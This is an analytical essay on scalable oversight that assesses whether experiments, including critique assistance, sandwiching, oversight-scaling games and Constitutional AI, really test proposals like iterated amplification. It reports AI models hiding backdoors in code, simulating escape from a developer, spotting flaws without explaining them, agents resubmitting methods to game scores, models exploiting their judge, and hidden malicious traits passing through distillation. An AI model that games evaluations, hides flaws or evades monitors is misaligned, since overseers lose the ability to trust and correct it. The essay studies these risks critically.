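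With the help, people also judged the model's own summaries more harshly, finding fault with 78% of them rather than 54% and giving lower ratings. Accepting bad criticisms probably explains little of this effect, because the people who wrote the misleading summaries judged 71% of the criticisms valid when people had help and 73% when they had none.

This should be compared with recursive reward modelling. Saunders and colleagues had the kind of trained helper that proposal relies on, and measured what the helper contributed. They did not train helpers for the helpers, or use the improved judgements to train a better summariser, which they name as a possible next step. The task was also easy enough for a person to do in about ten minutes, so people had little need of assistance.

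The study is therefore a partial implementation with the loop left open. It is better evidence about safety than the book experiment because someone was trying to deceive the evaluators. Even with help, though, the evaluators missed more than half of the planted flaws. The deceivers were people who wrote a few summaries each, and a model trained for a long time against the same evaluators might be much harder to catch.

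Saunders and colleagues also looked for flaws that a model can detect but doesn't explain. They had the model generate two answers, then picked the better one using either the model's own quality score or its written criticisms, which people checked. Using the quality score worked better on summaries, and the gap didn't shrink as models grew. A model that doesn't explain some of the flaws it detects is a problem for any proposal in which models help people evaluate other models.

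*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compares criticism with other kinds of help for people checking facts. People tended to trust the model too much when they saw its verdict with its evidence and reasoning, or with its confidence. Showing them contrasting verdicts in a debate format reduced this tendency, but they then did no better than unassisted raters even when the model was right, perhaps because they ignored it. So help that makes people more accurate on average can still make them worse at catching the model's mistakes, which is what matters for oversight.

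### Repeated sampling as a control

Since debate and amplification can both reduce to repeated sampling, a good experiment should compare the full method with repeated sampling that takes the same amount of work. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison with 32 people and 64 questions on each of five tasks. Some people answered the questions, others compared two answers and wrote a critique, and others compared two critiques and wrote a critique of those. Producing one critique of critiques takes about as much work as five answers, so the fair comparison is a majority vote among five answers. The figures are percentages correct, and the last column is the accuracy of the critique of critiques minus that of the majority vote.

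| Task | One answer | Vote among five answers | Critique of critiques | Gain beyond the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.11 | 55.80 | 60.94 | 5.14 |
| Mathematics | 66.29 | 81.81 | 90.62 | 8.81 |
| Chinese reading | 71.56 | 79.69 | 84.38 | 4.69 |
| Figure reasoning | 65.00 | 78.12 | 79.69 | 1.57 |
| Civil service exam | 69.69 | 83.59 | 85.94 | 2.35 |

On average, the critique of critiques beat a single answer by 16 points, but voting alone would have gained 11.5 of them. Without the vote column, a reader would credit the critiques with more than three times what they added. The gain over voting looks real in mathematics, but in figure reasoning it amounts to one question out of 64.

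Wen and colleagues then had people judge critiques written by AI models, on questions that most of the participants could not handle alone. The first two levels of critique helped, but a third made people less accurate. In mathematics, with the larger of two models, their accuracy fell from 70.31% to 65.62%. Each further level therefore made judging easier when people wrote the critiques, but this benefit seemed to end sooner when a model wrote them.

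In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a weak model criticises a stronger one, which then revises its answer. On a set of hard science questions, at least one of 16 revised answers was right for 90.40% of them, against 83.84% for 16 plain answers. But each revised answer takes two calls to the strong model. Eight revised answers, which take as many calls as 16 plain ones, still reach 86.36%. On competition mathematics, matching the number of calls reverses the result, with 85.00% for revised answers and 86.67% for plain ones.

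Their training method has a more serious limitation as a test of oversight. The critic suggests changes, but the strong model learns from a critique only if it passes a relevance check and the revised answer is correct. Jin and colleagues want to supervise models on tasks too hard for the supervisor to judge, where this check of the answer would not be available. With this filtering, the method is degenerate as oversight, though it may be a good way to raise scores. Step labels computed from final answers raise a similar difficulty for process-based supervision.

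### Fidelity and Type III error

People who evaluate social programmes have faced this problem for decades. Suppose a school adopts a drug-prevention course of ten lessons, the teachers give three of them, and the pupils behave as before. This result doesn't show that the full course is ineffective. Dobson and Cook (1980) used the term Type III error for judging a programme that nobody properly delivered. The name extends the terms used in statistics for finding an effect that isn't there (Type I error) and missing one that is (Type II error).

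Evaluators use "fidelity" to mean how closely people followed a programme's plan. Dane and Schneider reviewed 162 outcome studies of prevention programmes in *Program integrity in primary and early secondary prevention* (1998). Only 39 specified procedures for documenting fidelity, and only 13 of those considered whether differences in fidelity affected the results. Where researchers checked, programmes that followed the plan less closely often had worse outcomes.

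Evaluators normally invoke Type III error to protect a programme from undeserved blame, but the same reasoning applies to undeserved credit. If the pupils had stopped taking drugs when the teachers never gave the course, something else must have caused the change. Pooling schools that gave the course with schools that didn't understates its effect, whether good or bad. If the course lowers drug use by ten percentage points where teachers give it, but half the schools never do, the average reduction across all schools is five points. A harmful course would likewise look half as harmful as it is. A survey of "amplification-style" techniques that mixed partial, degenerate and merely similar ones would be just as hard to interpret.

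Dane and Schneider divided fidelity into several dimensions. Adherence is how closely people followed the plan, and dosage is how much of the programme they delivered. Programme differentiation, the dimension closest to the distinguishing mechanism, is whether participants received something different from the comparison group. A technique can do badly on dosage while doing well on differentiation, as happened in the toy experiments of 2018.

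### How strict should the standard be?

One objection to requiring strict fidelity is that no early proposal would earn credit, however much later work owes to it. Nobody builds an idea exactly as its author wrote it. Engineers change designs as they learn, and a proposal from 2018 could hardly specify how to train models that didn't exist yet.

An implementation has to keep only the proposal's distinguishing mechanism, so this objection would be a good one only if the rule counted every departure. Wu and colleagues fixed the decomposition, reversed the order of training and left out the final distillation, but their system is still a partial implementation because people judged work with help from the model they were training. For the same reason, Christiano and colleagues could replace the person with an algorithm, although this left out the value judgements that the person was there to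 make. Programme evaluators make similar allowances when a school moves a lesson from Monday to Thursday.

The objection is harder to answer when people disagree about what the mechanism is. An admirer can describe it so broadly that every use of a model to help with supervision qualifies. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* lists Constitutional AI and iterated amplification side by side as mechanisms of amplified oversight, which is reasonable in a survey but would be far too loose here. Only the original experiment will qualify if a critic describes the mechanism narrowly enough. The best protection against both problems is to take the mechanism from the author's published safety argument before looking at the results. Some cases will still be unclear. In the book experiment, one reader might regard access to the original text as an optional convenience and another as the only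 thing that would have made the overseer smart enough. They can settle this only by checking what the overseer was supposed to catch.

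## Capability gains and delivered safety properties

Developers can measure a capability gain by running a system on a benchmark and counting the right answers. The safety claims of the oversight proposals are much harder to measure. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that people struggle, by definition, to evaluate the tasks these methods are for. Tests that researchers can easily grade therefore don't cover the cases where people need the method, and in those cases researchers don't know whether it worked.

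One way around this is to run an experiment in which the overseers know less than the experimenters. Such an experiment needs:

1. Tasks that the overseers can't judge unaided. Otherwise their own judgement could explain a good result.
2. Reference answers from someone who can judge the tasks, kept away from both the overseers and the system in training.
3. Optimisation pressure strong enough to expose errors in the oversight. The system has to train or search for whatever the overseers reward.

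An experiment without selection pressure can easily miss a blind spot in the overseers' judgment. Suppose that one in 1,000 of a model's answers is wrong in a way that overseers prefer to a correct answer. A check of 100 ordinary answers has about a 90% chance of finding none of these. If developers instead generate 1,000 answers and keep the one that the same overseers rate highest, the chance of keeping one of these misleading answers is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

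### Sandwiching

The best-known design of this kind is in Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). Her example was GPT-3, which contained a lot of information about illness but tended to answer health questions as a random internet user might. She suggested "sandwiching" a model between a group of people less capable than it at some task and a group more capable. The less capable group uses the model and any other tools to try to reproduce the more capable group's judgements. A commenter warned that projects judged only by human feedback would reward answers that merely look good, and wanted the experts kept out of training entirely. Cotra agreed and said she should have emphasised this more.

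The design was untested when Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried a simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Participants answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant. Some questions came from MMLU, a set of exam questions that often require specialist knowledge. Others came from QuALITY, which asks about stories of around 5,000 words, and participants had only five minutes for each question. The figures below are percentages of correct answers.

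| | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| People with the model, weighted group vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts or untimed readers (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

The model's help closed about 55% of the gap between unaided individuals and the expert estimate on MMLU, and about 63% on QuALITY. Bowman and colleagues were interested in a model that has the knowledge to answer well but doesn't do so when simply asked. If people who lack the knowledge can reliably get it out of such a model, that is progress on oversight, even though a gain in accuracy looks like an ordinary capability gain.

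The results don't support the word "reliably." On 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, the group vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, but only 81% of those answers were right. That is about 16 mistakes, where a well-calibrated group would have made about one. Participants sometimes accepted false claims because the assistant made them sound plausible. On QuALITY, individual participants became better calibrated with the assistant's help, but higher accuracy didn't guarantee that people knew when to trust the answer.

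The experiment also departed from the design. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they did not have to work out for themselves whether their method was reliable. They probably learned little from this, since they barely improved between the first and second halves. Bowman and colleagues excluded one person, who did very well unaided, from each group of five, and say this makes it harder to observe cases where help fails. More important for the safety claims, nobody trained the assistant to get wrong answers past the participants.

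Bowman and colleagues call their method a trivial baseline and don't think the results justify using it to oversee more capable systems. Even a complete success would have been evidence only for overseeing a model by chatting with it, not for debate or amplification, although researchers could test either with the same experiment. Cotra had chosen not to tie her projects to a particular long-term proposal such as Christiano's.

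She also conceded that a model might behave well in training because it recognises that it is in training, and then behave differently afterwards. Better experts wouldn't fix this weakness. She hoped that milder forms of it would appear first and that researchers could study them.

### The gap between overseer and system

Sandwiching tests one group of overseers against one model. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens as the system becomes more capable relative to its overseer. Language models play four games in which an overseer, the Guard, tries to stop an opponent, the Houdini. In one game, the Houdini hides a backdoor in a program and the Guard inspects the code. In another, the Guard judges a debate. The other two are the party game Mafia and a simulated attempt by an AI to escape from the company developing it.

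They rated the players with Elo, the system used in chess. If the Guard's rating is *G* and the Houdini's is *H*, the Guard wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

so a Guard rated 400 points below its opponent wins one game in eleven. Each model received separate ratings as Guard and Houdini in each game. The team then fitted lines relating these to the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer.

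Engels and colleagues used the fitted lines to predict how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 general points above the first Guard. They predicted success rates of 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for backdoors and 9.4% for the simulated escape. A debate judge who guesses is right half the time, so the debate figure is barely better than chance.

These predictions allow for nested oversight, in which a Guard oversees a slightly stronger model, which then becomes the Guard for the next one. Like Christiano's argument for amplification, nested oversight works only if every step does. The model can be used to work out when nesting helps. Suppose, for illustration, that the final system is 800 points above the first Guard in general ability, and that ratings in the game rise point for point with general ability. Suppose also that overseeing is the easier role, so a Guard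 is rated 600 points higher than an equally capable Houdini.

| Number of steps | Houdini's rating minus Guard's, each step | Chance that one step succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 24% | 24% |
| 2 | −200 | 76% | 58% |
| 4 | −400 | 91% | 68% |
| 8 | −500 | 95% | 65% |

Four small steps are far better than one large one, though eight are slightly worse than four. Without the Guard's 600-point advantage, a single step succeeds about 1% of the time, and two steps succeed even less often. Nesting can therefore use an overseer's advantage over an equally capable system, but can't create one. In Christiano's scheme, the advantage is supposed to come from consulting several copies of the model. These games don't show whether it does.

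Even a game designed to measure oversight can end up measuring capability instead. Stronger Houdinis won the backdoor game more often because more of their backdoors functioned as programs. Among the backdoors that functioned, those from stronger models were no better at fooling the Guard, so the higher win rate isn't evidence that deception improves faster than detection. Engels and colleagues also prompted their models to deceive rather than training them to, so the Guards faced little of the pressure that a long training run would produce.

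Another measure is the performance gap recovered. A weak model supervises the training of a strong one, and researchers compare the result with what the strong model achieves when trained on correct answers:

(strong model with weak supervision − weak model) / (strong model with correct answers − weak model)

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents search for better ways to train a strong model with a weak supervisor. A score of 0 means the strong model did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it lost no performance from the weak supervision. On a set of judgements about chat answers, two of the researchers reached 0.23 after seven days of tuning earlier methods. Nine agents reached 0.97 in five days.

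This is further from a solution than it sounds, because the agents could request scores computed from the correct answers as often as they liked. People supervising a system beyond their own understanding would have no such scores. The agents also found shortcuts. In mathematics, one noticed that the most frequent answer to a problem was often correct. In coding, one grouped solutions by the model that wrote them and used the groups to predict which were right. The researchers had worked hard to remove patterns like these, so this is a good example of optimisation pressure exposing errors that careful people had missed.

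Wen and colleagues then tried one of the better methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It gained half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect that they failed to draw out what the model knew, so the result doesn't show that the method can't transfer.

### Benchmarks that rise with capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how closely safety benchmark scores, which researchers sometimes treat as direct evidence of safety, follow general capability. They ran 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that varied most between models. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and each model's value on it was its capability score. They then calculated the rank correlation between the capability score and the score on each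 safety benchmark, with safety scores arranged so that higher always meant safer.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, used in oversight experiments | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving conversational answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
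| GPQA | Graduate-level science, used in oversight experiments | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite prompts written to defeat refusals | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting capability improvements as safety advances.

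QuALITY, at the top of the table, is one of the two datasets in the sandwiching experiment. Its use there doesn't undermine the experiment, because Bowman and colleagues compared people with and without the help of one fixed model, so differences in capability between models can't explain what they found. But it would be a mistake to cite a new model's higher score on QuALITY or GPQA as progress in oversight.

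Ren and colleagues considered the reply that researchers should hold the model fixed, and they doubted that such norms last. One of their examples is a set of questions about social bias. Its creators included it only as a comparison for their real test, but developers reported results on it as a safety metric. This is a fair worry about how people use benchmarks, but it is no reason to reject an experiment that did hold the model fixed.

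Another objection to the study is that a property can improve with capability and still be worth having. If better models repeat fewer falsehoods, their users benefit, whatever caused the improvement. Ren and colleagues accept that scaling will probably improve such properties, and conclude that safety researchers should work on something else. Because the improvement was likely to happen anyway, it is weak evidence of whether an oversight proposal's mechanism works.

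The negative correlations are a bigger problem for anyone who counts capability gains as safety evidence. Among these models, the more capable ones tended to be more sycophantic, so learning that a model was more capable should have made one slightly less confident that it would avoid flattering users. The correlations may be different for current models. Ren and colleagues suspect that some older robustness tests once measured something distinct from capability but no longer do.

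### The argument from competitiveness

The best case for counting capability gains is that they are evidence a proposal can meet one of Christiano's own requirements. He wanted aligned assistants that could compete with unaligned alternatives, because a safe method gives little protection if developers have strong reasons to use an unsafe one.

It can be quite valuable evidence. Let C be the claim that a proposal is competitive and S the claim that it is safe. The proposal succeeds only if both are true, which has probability

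P(C and S) = P(C) × P(S | C)

With illustrative values of 0.5 for P(C) and 0.2 for the other term, the probability is 0.10. If an impressive result raises P(C) to 0.9 and leaves the other term unchanged, the probability nearly doubles to 0.18, although nobody has learned anything about the proposal's safety. This is why OpenAI's later claim that process supervision has a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performs better, would be good news if true.

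Good performance also makes developers more likely to adopt a method, which lets many more people find its faults. Cotra made a similar argument for working on useful models. She hoped researchers would encounter serious alignment problems while models were still too weak to cause a catastrophe and there was time to study the problems.

But in the example, further capability evidence can't raise the probability above 0.2. Only evidence about safety can. A system can also show better performance without showing that it is safe, as when a chain of thought improves a model's answers without faithfully reflecting how it reached them. Adoption is harmful if the safety claim is false, because many developers will then be relying on oversight that doesn't work.

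The gain also has to come from a version that keeps the proposal's distinguishing mechanism. Human overseers are slow and expensive, and a developer who removes them may get a faster system with better scores. That would show the degenerate version is competitive. It might even be evidence that the full version isn't competitive, since developers would have a commercial reason to leave the overseers out.

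### Automated alignment researchers

A study from August 2026 is a harder case because its safety results do measure safety. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. For each kind, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods, training the model for about 30 minutes at a time, and trying again after receiving scores.

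The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of their improvement over three to five benchmarks, so a method that achieved half the possible improvement on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that significantly reduced performance in mathematics, general knowledge or instruction following.

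For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The selected methods did better than the original models in almost all the simulated conversations run with Petri, an auditing tool, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise. These checks make safetywashing an unlikely explanation, especially as the 2024 study found that greater capability did not reduce sycophancy and jailbreaks, among other problems. But the tests are still proxies for behaviour in real use, and Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

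The comparison with human researchers is less reliable. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the deception gap and human researchers closed 20%. But the 28 researchers had at most eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

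These results don't clearly support any earlier oversight proposal. In amplification and recursive reward modelling, models help people judge work they couldn't judge alone, but these experiments used benchmarks to evaluate the work. Chen and colleagues chose these failures because benchmarks for them already existed, and contrast them with "hard-to-supervise" problems such as scalable oversight. The main experiments also used a strong model to improve much weaker ones.

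Process-based supervision has a slightly better claim to vindication. A monitor had to read and approve each method's code before training began, which resembles approving a step before its outcome is known. But the agents were still trying to raise a final score, an incentive that process-based supervision is meant to remove. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating. In 26 of those cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

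In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% for alignment on Petri, compared with 72% for the released model. This looks more like a weaker system overseeing a stronger one, but Sonnet never had to judge work that was beyond it. The models were also only two points apart on a general capability index (156 and 158), the early version had already had some alignment-related training, and the scores came from Petri audits.

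The results do support a different idea, having AI systems do alignment research. *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that automated researchers could do much of the work of testing and improving evaluation methods. Chen and colleagues provide good evidence that automated researchers can make progress on problems with reliable measurements. Their study leaves open the safety question for that plan, which is whether people could trust automated research that they can't easily check.

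The titles of such studies can suggest more than the studies show. On Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, the same work appears as Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a title that omits the words "well-characterized". Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), which announced the earlier search for weak-to-strong training methods, is subtitled "Using large language models to scale scalable oversight". The agents in that project did research on oversight rather than overseeing a system. They could contribute to a real test of amplification by proposing ways to help overseers. Experts would then have to grade the results on tasks that the overseers couldn't judge, and the agents could never see the grades.

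## AI feedback read as amplification

Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) lists AI feedback beside human feedback as an ordinary stage in building a language model. If AI feedback is a version of amplification, then amplification has been tried in practice on a large scale, with real value judgements instead of the toy problems of 2018. Whether AI feedback counts as amplification depends on the details of the method.

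### How Constitutional AI works

Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI in 2022. The process starts with an assistant trained only to be helpful, so it usually complies with harmful requests.

1. The assistant answers a prompt meant to provoke harmful behaviour. Asked how to hack into a neighbour's wifi, it recommends an app. The developers then tell it to criticise its answer, and it writes that hacking would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal.
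2. It rewrites the answer in light of the criticism, and now advises against hacking. The developers repeat the criticism and revision four times for each prompt, drawing one of 16 written principles at random each time.
3. A pretrained model learns to imitate the revised answers, along with ordinary helpful ones.
4. The model from step 3 writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A judge, which is another language model, reads both answers and a principle, such as choosing what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely say. Its probabilities for the two answers become the label.
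5. A reward model learns to predict the labels. Anthropic used 182,831 AI comparisons about harm and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness.
6. Reinforcement learning trains the model from step 3 to earn high scores from the reward model.

To evaluate the results, crowdworkers chatted with pairs of models and chose the better replies, making about 18,400 comparisons. They found the final models less harmful than models trained on human judgements of harm, and only slightly less helpful. The final models also rarely evaded sensitive questions, while the older ones often gave canned refusals.

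The comparison somewhat favoured AI feedback. Anthropic told the crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies. The human judgements used to train the older models were collected without this instruction, and Anthropic thinks they probably rewarded evasion. Even so, it was striking in 2022 that a short list of principles could do about as well as tens of thousands of human labels.

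Later work has mostly confirmed that the method is useful. Young (2026) cites findings that AI feedback gives results comparable to human feedback and that larger models make better judges. Developers can also pass on a model's reasoning as well as its preferences. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) studies student models that learn from a teacher model's written reasoning about safety.

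### The case for reading it as amplification

Related work predates Young's description of AI feedback as an instance of recursive supervision. In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (2022), Huang, Gu and colleagues had a large language model answer questions several times, reasoning step by step. They then fine-tuned the model on the answers on which its attempts agreed, without checking them against the correct answers. Its score rose from 74.4% to 82.1% on school mathematics problems and from 78.2% to 83.0% on a reading test.

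In a forum thread named after the paper *Large Language Models Can Self-improve*, one commenter compared training a model on the conclusions of its own reasoning to iterated amplification. They argued that if the original model roughly simulates a person, this is like training a new model on the conclusions of simulated people. The commenter called it a chance for sceptics to look for capabilities that fail to scale, or for alignment failures in amplified systems, but did not claim that it vindicated the proposal.

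People have since made a similar comparison with reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer. The writer gwern, whom Willison (2025) quotes, argued that much of the point of OpenAI's reasoning model o1 was "not to deploy it, but to generate training data for the next model". Once o1 reaches a right answer, developers can remove the dead ends from its reasoning and train a successor on the rest.

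Forethought, citing Christiano, describes a loop in which a model such as GPT-4o reasons at great length and a new model is trained to give the same final answers without the reasoning. The new model then reasons at length, and the process repeats. The essay calls this a plausible route to rapid progress, but says it is "not at all clear" that it would work, since the gains might run out quickly or each new model might have to be much larger.

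Two theoretical papers help explain why such methods work. *Mind the Gap* (2024) describes self-improvement as a process in which a model checks its own outputs, filters them and distils what is left. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* starts from the observation that models are often better at recognising a good answer than at producing one. Training a model on the answers it recognises as good can then let it produce one in a single attempt, without a search that takes a lot of compute, which is what distillation was supposed to do.

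The argument for AI feedback as amplification is that a judge with written principles and time to reason is stronger than the model it supervises, which has to answer without either. The reward model captures the judge's preferences, and reinforcement learning distils them into the weaker model. Anthropic's tests on 438 pairs of answers support the first step. Reasoning step by step made large judges significantly more accurate, and averaging over five chains of reasoning helped a little more.

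AI feedback also involves judgements about values and a learner rewarded by its overseer, both of which were missing in 2018. The reward gives the learner an incentive to exploit the overseer's mistakes. The absence of a person at each step doesn't rule out counting AI feedback as amplification, because Christiano did not consider the human essential.

This is a much better case than one based on a shared outline, but it is weaker for reasoning models, at least on gwern's account, because someone has to know which answers are right before keeping the successful attempts. In mathematics and programming a check is often available, so the loop resembles AlphaGo Zero, and its success is little evidence about supervision. Forethought also imagines a model that writes many essays, edits them and keeps those it rates highest for originality and insight. Success there would be far more relevant because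 no outside check exists.

Christiano's hope for safety depended on amplification preserving alignment, distillation preserving it too, and the amplified overseer being smart enough. AI feedback has to be tested against each of these conditions.

### Was the judge smart enough?

Anthropic's researchers wrote the 438 test pairs themselves and decided which answer in each was better, so the judge was working on questions that people could assess. Even on these questions, it was only approaching the accuracy of a reward model trained on several hundred thousand human labels. Anthropic expected models with more than 52 billion parameters to be competitive with such a reward model. Amplification needs an overseer that can do what people can't, whereas a judge as good as human labels is a cheaper substitute for people.

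The crowdworkers who compared the finished models were also ordinary readers of short conversations. The experiment did not test the judge on questions that experts could answer but the crowdworkers could not, so it could not show whether written principles and extra reasoning make up for missing expertise.

"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" shows what happens when a model is trained too much against an imperfect overseer. The overtrained models became overly harsh or added stock reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most of their replies to harmful prompts. This earned high scores without making the answers better. Anthropic could see the problem because platitudes are easy to recognise. It would be much harder to catch a model that had learned to fill its security reviews with whatever its judge scores highly.

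Writing out an argument first made the judge more accurate, but the judge then usually put nearly all its probability on one answer, even when the comparison was close. Models trained on these probabilities gave more extreme responses, so Anthropic limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%.

Young offers a simple mathematical model of what such a judge can and can't contribute. Each possible response is a point in a space, and three directions in that space matter:

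- *w*, the direction the model favours when it writes
- *v*, the direction the judge favours when it applies the principles
- *v*\*, the direction of responses that really are safe

Training on the judge's preferences changes the model's direction from *w* to *w* + λ*v*, where λ is the strength of the training. Under simplifying assumptions, a small amount of training makes the model safer exactly when *v* points at least partly towards *v*\*. In Young's example, the model's initial alignment with *v*\* is 0.10 and the judge's is 0.95, where 1 is perfect. One round with λ = 1 raises the model's alignment to about 0.63, although no new information has entered the system. The model already represented the difference between safe and harmful responses, and training taught it to use that difference.

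Young analyses one round, but the same step is easy to repeat. After *n* rounds with the same judge, the direction is

*w* + *n*λ*v*

so its alignment is about 0.78 after two rounds and 0.92 after ten. It approaches 0.95 and never passes it, because the model is simply turning towards the judge. Amplification was supposed to avoid this limit by building a better overseer from each new model.

The result also depends on the principles. With a constitution that points the judge the wrong way (an alignment of −0.8), one round takes the model to −0.40, worse than where it started. Young warns that such a constitution needn't look malicious, and one emphasising "authenticity" or "not being preachy" might have this effect.

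AI feedback provides no evidence about whether the overseer is smart enough in the cases amplification was designed for. The evidence for easier cases is mixed, since the judge was useful but the model learned to exploit it.

### Was anything decomposed?

The condition that amplification preserves alignment is about combining parts, since harmless parts might add up to a harmful whole. Constitutional AI has very little to combine, because the judge reads the whole conversation and both answers, then makes one choice. No overseer asks one copy of the model whether the advice is legal and another whether it is true, then weighs their replies, so the question is never decomposed.

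Criticism followed by revision comes closer to amplification, since finding a fault is a smaller task than writing a better answer. But Anthropic also had models revise their answers without criticising them first, and for large models this made no noticeable difference to the harmlessness scores. The criticisms were often inaccurate or exaggerated, and the revised answers still tended to be less harmful than the originals. The criticisms therefore can't have done much to strengthen the overseer. Anthropic kept them partly because they might make the process more transparent.

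Using 16 principles looks more like asking one question in several ways and averaging the answers than like dividing the question into parts. Each comparison uses one principle and the reward model learns from all the comparisons together, so one could see this as amplification that combines 16 partial judgements. Anthropic did find that using several principles made the reward model more robust. But many of the principles restate the same general idea of harm, and having more of them did not improve the harmlessness scores of revised answers.

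Huang and colleagues' method has the same limitation. The model attempts the whole question each time and the method selects the most common answer, so the amplified system is repeated sampling with a vote. The method does improve accuracy. One commenter in the forum thread offered the plausible explanation that training on the majority answer makes an inconsistent model more consistent. Another compared the process to a child practising the sums they already feel sure about, which could strengthen bad habits as well as good ones.

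None of these systems combines separately handled parts into a whole, so none can produce a harmful whole from harmless parts. AI feedback therefore does not test the condition.

### Does distillation preserve alignment?

Anthropic recognised that alignment could be lost from one model to the next. It wrote that models might supervise other models as their abilities grow if the supervisor's ability keeps pace and it stays aligned with people's goals. A test of the loop would have to measure the supervisor's ability and alignment after every round.

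Constitutional AI is a degenerate implementation of amplification because it ran only one round, with a judge that never changed. Anthropic tracked harmfulness during training, using 64 hand-picked prompts and 256 replies to each. The assistant trained only for helpfulness became more harmful as training went on, while the models trained with AI feedback became progressively less harmful. This is a good measurement of one round of training, but the new model never judged another, so there was no second round in which a small loss could grow.

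In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Llama 2 70B answers prompts, judges its own answers, and trains on those judgements for three rounds. It got better at both following instructions and judging its answers. This is the closest of these methods to Christiano's loop, because the overseer changes along with the learner. The result is also some evidence that judgement need not get worse over a few rounds. But a model could get better at judging answers to ordinary prompts while its goals slowly drift, and the safety argument has to rule out that drift.

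More direct evidence comes from subliminal learning, an effect that Alex Cloud and colleagues first demonstrated. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes how to repeat the experiment with three small open models. The researchers tell a teacher model that it loves owls, then ask it to continue sequences of numbers or chess moves. They delete any output that refers to owls, even subtly, and fine-tune a student on the rest. The student starts as a copy of the teacher model, but isn't told that it loves owls. A control student trains on numbers or moves from a teacher without a special interest in owls.

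In subliminal learning, the student acquires the teacher's preferences, such as a harmless affection for owls, although its training data are about something else. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that a student is also likely to inherit malicious traits that researchers have fine-tuned into its teacher. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that filtering data by meaning may not be enough to control what the student inherits.

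According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), the instruction to love owls pushes the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, which leaves slight traces in the numbers it writes. A student that learns to produce the same numbers ends up with a push in a similar direction. This explanation fits the finding that the effect works mainly when teacher and student start from the same model. But *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites work showing transfer between different models when the prompts cover a broad enough range of subjects.

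In Christiano's amplification loop, the student and the copies that help its overseer are versions of the same model, so conditions favour the transfer of hidden traits. If the teacher is trying to help, some of that disposition may carry over without anyone specifying it, which would support the induction. But a flaw that nobody has noticed may carry over too, and people inspecting the training data would then see only good answers or harmless numbers.

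AI feedback passes on choices between answers, not text that the judge has written, but those choices can apparently carry the judge's bias too. Researchers have also transferred hidden traits by selecting examples from existing preference data according to how well they agreed with a biased teacher.

Subliminal learning shows that distillation can preserve traits, but it doesn't show that the desired traits are preserved. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared ordinary instruction-tuned models with models that had learned to reason from a stronger teacher. On harmless prompts, the distilled models were slightly more toxic (20.28% against 17.72%) and gave stereotyped answers more than twice as often (10.50% against 4.91%). They did much better on privacy, and under one attack they leaked information 49.70% of the time, compared with 96.53% for the instruction-tuned models.

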